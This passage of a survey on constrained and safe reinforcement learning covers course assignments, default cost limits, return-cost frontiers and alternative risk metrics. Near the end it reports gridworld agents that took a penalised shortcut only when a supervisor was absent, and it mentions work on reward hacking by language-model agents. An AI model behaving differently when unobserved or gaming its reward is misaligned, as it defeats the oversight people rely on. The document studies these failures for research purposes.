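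TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) is a compact example. Students design a small grid world with pools of lava and train an agent in it, with and without a shield. The 100 points are divided as follows:

- 20 for designing an interesting environment
- 10 for a run without a shield, which should show violations piling up
- 30 for finding shield settings so strict that the agent can never reach its goal
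- 40 for finding settings that keep the agent out of the lava.

The third task is an excellent exercise. Students in Graz have to produce an agent too constrained to move, which the Carleton College students did by accident and spent much of their term working out why. The Graz students also decide where the lava goes, so they can see how the hazard, the safety rule and the agent's behaviour depend on one another. A course using OmniSafe could easily borrow the idea by asking students to set a limit so low that the robot stops moving.

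In 2025, the University of New South Wales set a larger assignment, worth a quarter of the final grade, for its artificial intelligence course. A commercial homework-help site hosts a copy of the full text, *COMP3411/COMP9814 Artificial Intelligence Assignment 2* (2025). Students train an agent to cross a 10-by-10 grid with 15 hazards, first without protection and then with a shield they train themselves. The target is zero violations throughout training, which is much stricter than a limit on the average number of violations.

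The shield is a neural network that sorts each possible move into one of four classes, from entering a hazard immediately to staying at least three steps away. Students choose how many classes to block. In the assignment's sample results, blocking only immediate hazards gives no violations and a 98.2% success rate. Blocking everything within two steps of a hazard also gives no violations, but it makes the agent so cautious that it reaches the goal only 3.5% of the time.

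Students earn more marks for understanding than for code. Of the 25 marks, 12 depend on a discussion with a tutor about topics such as constrained Markov decision processes and the difference between false alarms and missed dangers. Nine are for the implementation and four are for taking part in tutorials.

In the exercise, a search algorithm labels all 336 possible moves without human involvement. This is less realistic than the setting described in the introduction, where a human monitor occasionally steps in and the agent has to generalise from those few interventions. Worse, one of the network's ten inputs, the distance from the next square to the nearest hazard, determines the correct class by itself, so the network only has to learn to classify moves by that number.

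The assignment's measure of success could also easily mislead students into thinking that a harsher penalty stopped the agent from learning. Students compare a penalty of 0.1 per step with a penalty of 1, and the sample graph shows success rates of about 97% and 0%. But the formula counts an episode as a success only if its total reward is positive. Reaching the goal earns 10 and takes at least 18 steps, so with a penalty of 1 per step even a perfect agent has a negative total and scores 0%.

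The University of Twente master's assignment *Safe Robot Learning* uses constrained reinforcement learning, but limits the robot's energy instead of the number of accidents. The student implements an algorithm and compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation or on a real robot. Energy is a promising choice because an engineer can measure it directly, and a robot arm that carries less energy does less damage when it hits someone. However, an energy limit doesn't restrict where the robot goes, so a slow robot could still go somewhere it should not.

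Other student projects define safety more simply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning (Safe-RL) in Duckietown*, by Steinmüller and Abdelhafez, describes Jan Steinmüller's thesis project, which trained small robot cars to follow a lane and defined safety as staying on the road. At the Indian Institute of Science, the 2022 course project *Implementing Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning (CISR)* extended a method in which an artificial teacher guides the agent through a series of protected training stages.

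### How far the suites have reached into courses

General reinforcement learning courses seem to leave constraints out of their homework, judging by a few prominent examples. The four assignments in Tsinghua University's *Assignments* (2025) cover bandit algorithms, Markov decision processes, temporal difference and policy gradient methods, and deep reinforcement learning. The third homework in Stanford University's introductory course covers learning from human preferences with a simulated hopping robot. A robot-learning course's *Programming Assignments* range from imitation learning to offline reinforcement learning, and the listed topics also include no constrained task.

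Constrained methods appear more often in specialised courses. The 2024 version of Carnegie Mellon's *16-883 Special Topics*, a course on provably safe robotics, included one lecture on them. The course's 2025 homework used SPARK, a different suite that suited its focus on humanoid robots. Stanford's *MS&E 318*, an advanced doctoral seminar, covers Lagrangian methods and safe reinforcement learning. Stanford's *Learning Goals* (2026) include comparing Lagrangian methods with alternatives and critically evaluating the safety claims in published papers.

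The clearest example of a benchmark suite used in a scheduled course is safe-control-gym, a rival to Safety Gym developed at the University of Toronto. In a project for the university's course AER1217, listed on Ecosyste.ms, students edit one file to write a controller for a small drone. Having the developers on campus probably made it easier to turn their research code into coursework.

Researchers at Peking University developed Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, but no public syllabus or assignment from there is known to use either. Its courses may well use them on internal pages. Nobody has published a census of courses in this field, and many universities keep their homework behind a login, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that the suites are rarely taught.

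Download and popularity figures don't measure how much these suites are used in teaching. In July 2026, PKU-Alignment's GitHub page showed 159 forks, or personal copies of the code, for OmniSafe and 81 for Safety-Gymnasium. The Carleton College group made a fork for their project, but the count would also include forks made by companies or doctoral students.

In the publicly available work, students have used Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe seriously in final-year projects and theses, where they have weeks to install software, train agents and repeat failed runs. None of the homework described here uses either suite, or Safety Gym. Computing time is one likely reason. The New South Wales agent learns in 1,000 short episodes on a 100-square grid, while a single run of the Carleton College car took about 10 million steps.

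### A festival game with a safety score

Members of the public have also tried weighing reward against cost. At a London science festival in 2026, visitors could use Imperial College London's *Can You Train AI to Stay Safe?* (2026) to train an agent to play Pac-Man or drive a simulated car. They set the cost of hitting a ghost or another car, watched the agent learn, and compared results on a leaderboard. The same research group's tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more formal approaches for specialists.

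The poster calls the game constrained reinforcement learning, but its formula, "safe score = reward - safety cost", sets no limit on the safety cost. Visitors choose the size of the penalty, so an agent with enough coins could hit several ghosts and still finish at the top. Ray and colleagues argued for a limit because of this problem. A better version of the game would ask visitors how many collisions they would accept and disqualify any agent that exceeded that number.

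## How the choice of cost limit changes results

Many researchers who use Safety-Gymnasium don't choose a cost limit themselves, because the software defaults to 25 and the papers they compare their results against used the same value. Visitors to the festival game, however, had to decide what cost to assign to a collision.

### How 25 spread

Ray and colleagues gave no reason for the cost limit of 25 they used in 2019. Stooke and colleagues and Gronauer soon tried other limits, but Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe made 25 their standard setting, and new papers have kept using it. In September 2025, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applied it to Goal and Button tasks. In February 2026, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applied it to eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and listed it in a table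 of settings alongside the learning rates. In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and Cong made it the default on eight tasks in *SGPC*, though they also tried limits of 15 and 5 on four of them.

*CRAX* (2026), which introduced a new benchmark suite in June, also applies the cost limit of 25 to tasks that did not exist in 2019. It counts an algorithm as safe in an environment if its cost is below 25, and ranks the safe algorithm with the highest reward first in that environment.

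Researchers rarely explain why they use a particular limit on a particular task. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) do so in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They used a limit of 5 on three velocity tasks, 20 on Goal, 35 on Push and 40 on Button. They argue that limits should rise with difficulty, because a loose limit has no effect on an easy task and a tight one makes a hard task infeasible. To check this, they repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button. The other methods also earned very little on both tasks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the methods had become indistinguishable.

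That overstates the result, since the costs on Push still ranged from 14.42 to 28.21. More importantly, the argument is about what makes an experiment informative, not how much harm is acceptable. Button has moving obstacles, yet it gets the loosest limit because PPO does poorly on it. Other algorithms do better, and on PointButton1 one of the methods Liu and colleagues propose earned a return of 33.8 at a cost of only 8.8.

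### Two algorithms that change rank

Suppose algorithms A and B train the same robot on the same task, and each ends training with a cost exactly equal to whatever limit it is given.

| Algorithm | Return at a limit of 10 | Return at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 18 |

A earns twice as much reward as B at a cost limit of 10, but B is better by a fifth at 25, so two papers that each test at only one of these limits can both be correct and still rank A and B differently.

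A designer who can accept an average cost of 15 can, with either algorithm, choose at random between the two trained policies at the start of each episode, with a two-thirds chance of choosing the stricter one. This gives a return of 13 with A and 10 with B, so A is the better choice, although B is better at the standard limit. At an average cost of 20, both give a return of 14.

Plotting an algorithm's return against its cost gives a curve called the return-cost frontier. The slope is the return gained for each extra unit of cost, which is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Where the slope is steep, tightening the cost limit greatly reduces return.

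The slope is also the price that a Lagrangian method is looking for, so the right multiplier for B is 0.8.

### Frontiers for eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how return and cost vary with the Lagrange multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four were navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1), and four were velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). On each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 10. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training.

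They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier, under limits of 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. One was a fixed multiplier, read off the earlier runs at the point where the cost curve crossed the limit. The other two were automatic: the ordinary gradient update and PID control. With ten seeds for every setting, the experiments took

$$8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480 \text{ runs},$$

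or about 57,000 core-hours. That is 148 days on a 16-core computer.

The curve of return against cost has a very different shape in each task. On Circle1, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off, so a limit well below 20 greatly reduces return and a limit above it gains little. On Button1, the slope is roughly constant, so no limit is an obvious choice. The curve for Hopper, a one-legged runner, is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that.

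In the comparison runs on Hopper with a cost limit of 25, the fixed multiplier reached a return of 1,292 at a cost of 6.3, while one of the automatic updates reached 1,683 at a cost of 24.5. With a limit of 400, the same automatic update had the same return, but its cost rose to 358. The robot broke its speed limit on about 333 more steps per episode with no increase in return. The fixed multiplier exceeded the limit of 400, with a return of 1,980 at a cost of 429.

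These numbers also show that the robot can do better than the measured curve. Choosing at random between a policy with a cost of 24.5 and one with a cost of 429 could give an average cost of 358 and a return of about 1,927, well above the measured 1,683. The frontiers therefore describe what PPO learned with these settings, and another algorithm can produce a different frontier on the same task. When Spoor and colleagues ran SAC on Circle1 with five seeds, its curve had a different shape and generally less return for the same cost.

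Slopes are hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues found steeper curves on the velocity tasks and describe the limits on those tasks as more restrictive, but they also attribute the difference to the scale of the returns and costs.

### Gradient and PID updates under different limits

The first version of the study, from October 2025, covered only the four navigation tasks, each with a limit of 25. The gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle1 and Goal1 and beat it on Button1 and Push1. The March 2026 revision added the velocity tasks and a second limit for every task. With these additions, neither automatic update was consistently best.

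Raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 reversed the ranking of the gradient and PID updates on both Hopper and Ant. The reversals went in opposite directions, so the results don't support a simple rule such as using PID when the limit is strict. On Goal1 with a limit of 25, none of the three methods kept its average cost within the limit.

Some of these wins are much smaller than the variation between seeds. On Hopper, the losing update exceeded the limit of 25 by only 1.6, while the standard deviation of its cost across seeds was about 16. On Ant, both automatic updates earned less under a limit of 400 than under 25. Every policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400, so training must have gone worse under the looser limit. The study tested PID with only one group of settings and no derivative term, so better tuning might change PID's rank.

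Loosening the cost limit does not always improve performance. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, tested limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on a task that limits the power the hands use. CPO played more accurately under the two loosest limits, but CUP was least accurate under the loosest one. Both algorithms exceeded the strictest limit at the end of training. With three seeds per limit, the result for CUP could easily be chance.

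Spoor and colleagues recommend that researchers test at more than one limit, and they suggest values for each task.

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

None of the recommended limits is 25. Each task has at least one limit on a steep part of its curve and one on a flatter part, so that algorithms are tested on both. The recommendations are useful for comparing algorithms, but they aren't estimates of acceptable harm. For example, a limit of 400 lets a robot run too fast for 40% of a 1,000-step episode.

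### Training to a stricter limit than the one required

In Liu and colleagues' results, the ranking of methods on PointGoal1 changes with the cost limit. The table shows return and then cost for two of the established methods they tested: CVPO, which solves a constrained problem at each update, and TD3-PID, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier by PID control.

| Limit during training | CVPO | TD3-PID |
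|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 23.9 / 23.1 |
| 15 | 26.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 11.5 |
| 5 | 25.8 / 7.3 | 22.8 / 3.4 |

With a cost limit of 25, CVPO has the highest return of the seven methods compared, and its cost is just within the limit. With limits of 15 and 5, CVPO exceeds the limit, and TD3-PID has the highest return among the methods that comply.

Plotting the same numbers as frontiers changes the conclusion about the limit of 15. CVPO trained with a limit of 5 has a cost of 7.3, which also meets a limit of 15, and its return of 25.8 is higher than TD3-PID's 24.4. CVPO misses its target but gets more return for a given cost, so a designer who needs a cost below 15 would do better to train CVPO with a limit of 5. For a required limit of 5, TD3-PID is still the better choice, since none of these CVPO agents has a cost that low.

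Lagrangian methods often miss their cost limits, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether people should routinely train with a stricter limit than they need. This is a sensible precaution, but it can raise the cost. Liu and colleagues found that TD3 with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier had an average cost on Hopper of 7.3 under a limit of 15 and 390 under a limit of 5. Anyone who tightens the limit therefore has to measure the cost again.

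*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) reports similar sensitivity in a medical setting. Its experiments varied the limit only from 2.8 to 3.3, but some versions of CPO and PCPO were much safer at some values than at others. The paper recommends choosing the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of treatment decisions. This is good advice for the limit used in training, but the limit a patient needs should not depend on which algorithm a hospital uses.

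### The case for a common limit

A shared limit lets readers compare scores between papers and prevents researchers from choosing whichever limit makes their method look best. In the invented example, B's developer would otherwise test at 25 and A's at 10. Testing at a single limit also takes less computing time.

Testing at several limits, agreed in advance for each task, would prevent the same abuse. Researchers who train agents on fixed recordings already compare methods this way. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method at several limits and divides the cost by the limit in force, as Safety-Gymnasium's scores do. Some of the methods take the allowed cost as an input, so a single trained policy can be tested at every limit. The others must be retrained for each limit.

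*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of practical planning problems, instead compares algorithms across many trade-offs between reward and constraint violations. It first removes any algorithm that another beats on both. It then scores the rest with 101 weightings of the two and favours the algorithm that scores highest under the most weightings. This uses all the available results, but a designer with a firm limit still has to check which algorithms meet it.

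The Leiden study used 2,480 runs, but 2,000 of them went into drawing the frontiers, which other researchers don't need to repeat. Testing at two limits instead of one doubles the number of training runs in a comparison, which is a substantial but acceptable increase given how much the results depend on the limit.

A stronger objection is that the recommended limits come from PPO's curves. On PointGoal1, PPO's curve is steep around 15, whereas CVPO lost only 4% of its return when its cost fell from 24.9 to 7.3. The limits will probably need revising as algorithms improve, but they are based on measurements of each task, and no one has offered comparable evidence for 25.

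### An exercise: sweep the limit and defend one point

A class can draw a small frontier with OmniSafe. PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 is a good choice because the task is familiar and the algorithm is short enough to study. The following program trains it under five limits with three seeds each:

```python
import omnisafe

for limit in [5.0, 10.0, 15.0, 25.0, 40.0]:
    for seed in [0, 1, 2]:
        cfgs = {'seed': seed,
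                'lagrange_cfgs': {'cost_limit': limit}}
        agent = omnisafe.Agent('PPOLag', 'SafetyPointGoal1-v0',
                               custom_cfgs=cfgs)
        agent.learn()
```

At the speed Spoor and colleagues report, 15 runs of 10 million steps would take about 100 core-hours, or a little over six hours on a computer using all 16 cores. Memory may be the tighter constraint, since each of their runs used 13.8 GB. A teacher can also give each student one or two runs and pool the results.

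The work then has four parts:

1. Before training, students write down what a hazard stands for, such as wet paint or a drop down a stairwell, and how many steps inside one they would accept per episode.
2. After training, they test every agent on at least 100 new episodes and plot its average return against its average cost, with a separate dot for each seed. The horizontal axis should show the cost the agent actually incurred, because many agents will miss their limits.
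3. They calculate the slope between neighbouring limits and mark where tightening the limit becomes expensive.
4. They choose one point on the plot and defend it in writing to someone who would bear the harm.

Students with less computing time can instead compare several fixed penalty weights on cost. *HASARD* (2025), a suite of tasks in which agents act on camera images, used weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and obtained a wide range of trade-offs between reward and cost. Students can read the plot in the same way, but they can't aim for a particular cost limit.

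The fourth part deserves most of the marks. Many students will choose the point where the curve bends, because a stricter limit would lose a lot of return there. That doesn't show that the remaining harm is acceptable. If the hazard is a stairwell, there may be no defensible point with a cost above zero, and the right answer is then that none of the trained agents should be used.

A bad limit is easier to spot on the curve. A teacher can show the CVPO results to a student who defends a limit of 25 on PointGoal1 and ask why a 4% higher return justifies more than three times as many unsafe steps.

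## What an average cost limit leaves unmeasured

Of the two robots with an average cost of 25, the steady one spends 25 steps inside the circles in every episode, and the uneven one spends 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both meet a limit of 25, and their cost rates are also the same.

### Four other rules for the same two robots

Ray and colleagues mention several alternatives to a limit on the average. Let $X = \sum_t c_t$ be the total cost of one episode. A chance constraint limits how often that total reaches a set level $C$:

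$$P(X \ge C) \le \delta.$$

Suppose the designer allows a cost of 50 or more in at most 5% of episodes. The steady robot never reaches 50, so it passes. The uneven robot reaches it in 10% of episodes and fails. If the designer raised $\delta$ to 10%, the uneven robot would pass even if its bad episodes had a cost of 1,000 each, because the rule does not measure how far a total exceeds $C$.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take this into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and the constraint is

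$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, X - \nu)\big] \Big\} \le d.$$

The minimisation finds the cut-off $\nu$ between the bad episodes and the rest. Over the worst tenth of episodes, the steady robot averages 25 and the uneven one 250. (Some papers use $\alpha$ for the share of episodes left out, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here.)

A per-state constraint does not add costs up at all:

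$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le d \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

With an indicator cost and $d = 0$, both robots fail, since both enter the circles. This rule suits systems in which even one violation is unacceptable, such as a data centre that must never overheat.

The last rule is an almost-sure budget, which every episode has to meet with probability one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, write it as a condition on $z_t$, the remaining budget at step $t$:

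$$z_t \ge 0 \text{ for all } t, \text{ with probability } 1.$$

Without discounting, the steady robot ends each episode with exactly zero budget left and passes. The uneven robot breaks the rule on the 26th unsafe step of its bad episode.

| Rule | Steady robot | Uneven robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | passes | passes |
| Cost of 50 or more in at most 5% of episodes | passes | fails |
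| Average of the worst tenth at most 25 | passes | fails |
| No unsafe step in any state | fails | fails |
| Every episode within a budget of 25 | passes | fails |

The uneven robot does less harm when a single unsafe step ruins an episode, such as by contaminating a sterile room. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint. By that count, 90% of the uneven robot's episodes are safe and none of the steady robot's are. The paper also reports the largest violation in any test episode, which would reveal the uneven robot's bad episodes.

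The costs of trained agents can be just as uneven. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) tested CPO on PointGoal1 and found an average cost of 42.60 over all episodes and 85.20 over the worst half. Since the second number is exactly double the first, the better half of the episodes had no cost.

### Almost-sure budgets in practice

Sootla and colleagues show how agents can meet an average limit while going far over budget in some episodes. They trained agents to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. The agents trained with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The version of Sauté built on TRPO had the best overall results on this task.

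Sauté's guarantee is exact only with an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, which no program can use. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but penalties of 10,000 and above produced new outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

On a Safety Gym task with the Point robot, a few Sauté episodes still exceeded the cost budget of 20, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it regularly. Most Sauté episodes earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, though a few very poor ones lowered its average. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes was a reasonable substitute on the Point and Car tasks, but it failed on a robot-arm task.

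Later results in *CRAX* are less encouraging. PPO with Sauté kept its average cost below 25 in 38% of the easiest environments and 12% of the hardest. A policy that kept every episode within a budget of 25 would also have an average within 25, so most of these agents fell short of an almost-sure guarantee. A stricter rule does not by itself produce a safer agent, since PPO-Lagrangian, which constrains only the average, met the limit in 88% of the easiest environments and 100% of the hardest.

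### Measuring harm during learning

A robot can crash thousands of times during training and still meet any of these rules at the end. Ray and colleagues proposed cost rate for this reason, but many later comparisons, including Safety-Gymnasium's results tables, focus on the finished policy. *SafeOR-Gym* scores algorithms on average reward and cost in evaluation, and *CRAX* reports violations during training in an appendix. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposed separate metrics for training and testing, on the grounds that each phase shows details that the other does not.

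Several newer papers propose their own training metrics, which can give very different results for the same run. The earlier run of 1,000 episodes had a cost of 100 in each of the first 200 episodes and 20 in each of the rest, under a limit of 25. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes over the limit, which is 20% for this run, and their average excess, which is 75. *CSPO* also reports how often the cost is over the limit, but counts only after the first 30% of training. The run would score zero on that metric, although more than half of its unsafe steps came in the first 200 episodes. *CSPO* also measures how quickly an agent gets back under the limit, which helps detect oscillation but reveals little about the harm an untrained agent does.

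*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal without violating any constraint. A robot that never moves can do well on cost rate, but it scores zero on this count. However, crashes in episodes where the agent never reaches the goal don't affect the count, so an agent with 100 safe successes can get the same score whether it crashes 10 times or 900.

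### Long and short violations

Eckel and colleagues object that final cost and cost rate both ignore how unsafe steps are spread out, so eight unsafe steps in a row count the same as eight separate one-step crossings of a boundary. They consider the long violation more harmful and also less informative, because an agent learns where the boundary is from steps close to it.

Their metric is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, it divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, by the episode's length $l_\tau$. The batch gets the highest of these values, and EMCC is the average over batches:

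$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D[\text{MCC}_D].$$

In an episode of 1,000 steps, 25 unsafe steps in a row get an expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) score of 0.025, while 25 isolated ones score 0.001. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches.

They tested five algorithms with three seeds each on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a new task with four levels. In Circle2D, a point tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden disc, and the best safe route is a corridor on the far side. The table shows the two comparisons most relevant to their argument. WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian are both off-policy, but WCSAC limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its average.

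| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | Final cost (limit) | EMCC in each third of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 8.28 (5) | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.01 (5) | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
| PointCircle1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 74.73 (25) | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| PointCircle1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 182.40 (25) | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |

On Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst violations late in training lasted more than twice as long as CPO's. Comparing only the final policies would not show this, because WCSAC's is by far the safer one.

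The PointCircle1 result is harder to accept because EMCC gives the better score to SAC-Lagrangian, which was unsafe on about twice as many steps and finished at more than seven times the cost limit. A robot that briefly leaves the permitted area on every lap would produce this result, since its violations would be frequent but short. EMCC adds information about duration, but it can't replace a count of unsafe steps. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the cost curve, because TRPO-Lagrangian had low EMCC values on Circle2D after settling on a short route straight through the forbidden area.

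Batch size also affects the comparison. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the off-policy methods collected only one. The maximum over 20 episodes is usually higher than the value for a single episode, so EMCC is biased against CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO scored better on Circle2D despite this bias, which strengthens that result, but the bias weakens the result on PointCircle1.

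### Severity and near misses

An indicator cost doesn't measure how far a robot is inside a hazard or how narrowly it misses one. A robot that speeds past a hazard one centimetre from its edge incurs no cost. *CRAX* makes some costs depend on severity. In one task, a walking robot incurs a higher cost the deeper its foot lands in a hazard. But *CRAX* keeps the limit of 25 for these tasks, and with a graded cost, 25 is no longer a count of unsafe steps.

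An indicator cost also records when an accident happens but not the mistake that led to it. A driver who hits the car in front may have made the mistake several seconds earlier by not braking. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) studies this problem with recordings that stop at the first unsafe step. Each recording has one label, which shows that a violation happened but not which earlier decisions contributed to it.

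The most serious problem is that an agent with no prior knowledge must have accidents to learn from an indicator cost. Before the first accident, every recorded cost is zero, so the cost network can't learn from the data that driving towards a pillar is worse than driving away from it. After a crash, the network learns that the last step was dangerous, but it needs more crashes to learn that the steps before it were dangerous too. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) make the same point about penalties in the reward. They wanted no violations at all during learning, so they gave the agent some knowledge in advance.

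Their method uses a continuous measurement, such as a temperature or a distance, and a model of how the next action will change it. If the current value is $\bar c$, the limit is $C$ and the model predicts a change of $g^\top a$ for action $a$, a "safety layer" replaces $a$ with the nearest action that it predicts to be safe:

$$a^* = a - \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top a + \bar c - C}{g^\top g}\right) g.$$

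Suppose a motor is at 80 degrees with a limit of 90, and full power ($a = 1$) would raise its temperature by 20. The layer cuts the power to 0.5, which takes the motor to exactly 90.

Dalal and colleagues report no violations during reinforcement learning in their simulated tasks. But they first trained their model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and each episode ended if the agent broke a constraint. The count leaves out those earlier accidents. Relying on earlier data is reasonable for a data centre that already has years of logs, but it doesn't help a new robot that has none. The method also assumes that a correction one or a few steps ahead is enough to avoid danger.

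*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces the indicator cost with a measure of nearby risk. A designer writes rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". When a rule covers the robot's situation, the program samples other states covered by the same rule and checks what the policy would do in each, without the robot having to visit them. If the policy would drive forward in 81 out of 100, the penalty is 0.81. With 100 samples, the estimate averaged 76.00%, compared with 76.53% from formal verification, and took about 0.05 seconds instead of more than two and a half minutes.

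They tested the trained agents in an unfamiliar simulated room with fixed and moving obstacles.

| Method | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with an indicator penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the nearby-risk penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The nearby-risk penalty beat the indicator penalty on both measures. It matched PPO-Lagrangian on cost and reached three times as many goals. But part of this advantage comes from the extra knowledge in the rules. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to write for a robot with unknown dynamics. When the robot has an accident that the rules don't cover, the program creates a new rule from it, so some learning still depends on accidents.

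A simpler approach is to enlarge the danger zone. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), one cost function for a Push task marks the robot as unsafe within 0.3 metres of a hazard's centre or 0.45 metres of a pillar's. This function marked only 2% of the recorded samples as unsafe, so the researchers asked for a revision to meet their required range of 10% to 30%. That range may help an algorithm learn, but it doesn't estimate how much of the recorded behaviour was dangerous.

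*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a distance. Its method learns the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state in exactly one step, two steps and so on, and gives the agent these probabilities. The predictions are learned from the agent's own past, so they too become useful only after the agent has entered an unsafe state.

### Harms the agent was not told about

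All of these methods rely on someone having identified the harm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests what agents do when nobody has identified it. In this DeepMind suite, an agent moves through small grids one square at a time. The agent receives a reward, $R$, but the evaluator scores it with a performance function, $R^*$, that the agent never sees.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a grid in which a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points and each step deducts one point. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. This route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, because the evaluator deducts 10 for the trapped box. A slightly longer route keeps the box movable and earns 43 on both measures, so an agent that maximises its reward will take the quicker route and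 trap the box.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. On this grid and three others, both learned to earn a high reward but had poor hidden scores. Neither had a mechanism for constraints, but a constrained agent whose cost function omitted the box would have had the same incentive to trap it. In one of the other three grids, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present, and both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was away.

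The suite's separate grid for safe exploration is closer to Safety Gym because the agent can observe its distance from water that would destroy it. Both algorithms solved the task but entered the water more than 100 times. Neither could use the distance as a constraint, so this result doesn't show how a constrained method would do.

Leike and colleagues defend scoring an agent on something it can't observe, which may seem unfair, by arguing that real designers leave things out and that an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They wanted solutions that generalise, such as a preference for reversible actions, rather than agents tuned to the hidden scores. Safety Gym has no equivalent test, but an evaluator could create one by counting how often agents hit the cost-free vase in Goal1.

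A hidden score can also mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models from 2025 on the grids. One model had an excellent hidden score on a grid that tests whether an agent will let people switch it off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square for an item to collect.

### What a different cost function can fix

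Ray and colleagues argue that well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, and they are right about most of the rules above. A designer can turn a chance constraint into an ordinary CMDP by adding the running total of cost to the state and assigning a new cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose total reaches $C$. The average of the new cost is the probability of a bad episode, so the designer only has to limit that average to $\delta$. For the uneven robot, with $C = 50$, the average is 0.1.

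An almost-sure budget can be expressed with the same construction by setting a cost of 1 for exceeding the budget and a limit of zero, because a cost that is never negative averages zero only if it is zero with probability one. CVaR requires a search for the cut-off $\nu$, but for any given $\nu$ it is also an average that depends on the running total. A counter of consecutive unsafe steps would make it possible to penalize long violations, and a cost based on distance or impact speed would cover near misses and severity. The objections to averages and indicator costs therefore apply to the usual implementation of the formalism, not to the formalism itself.

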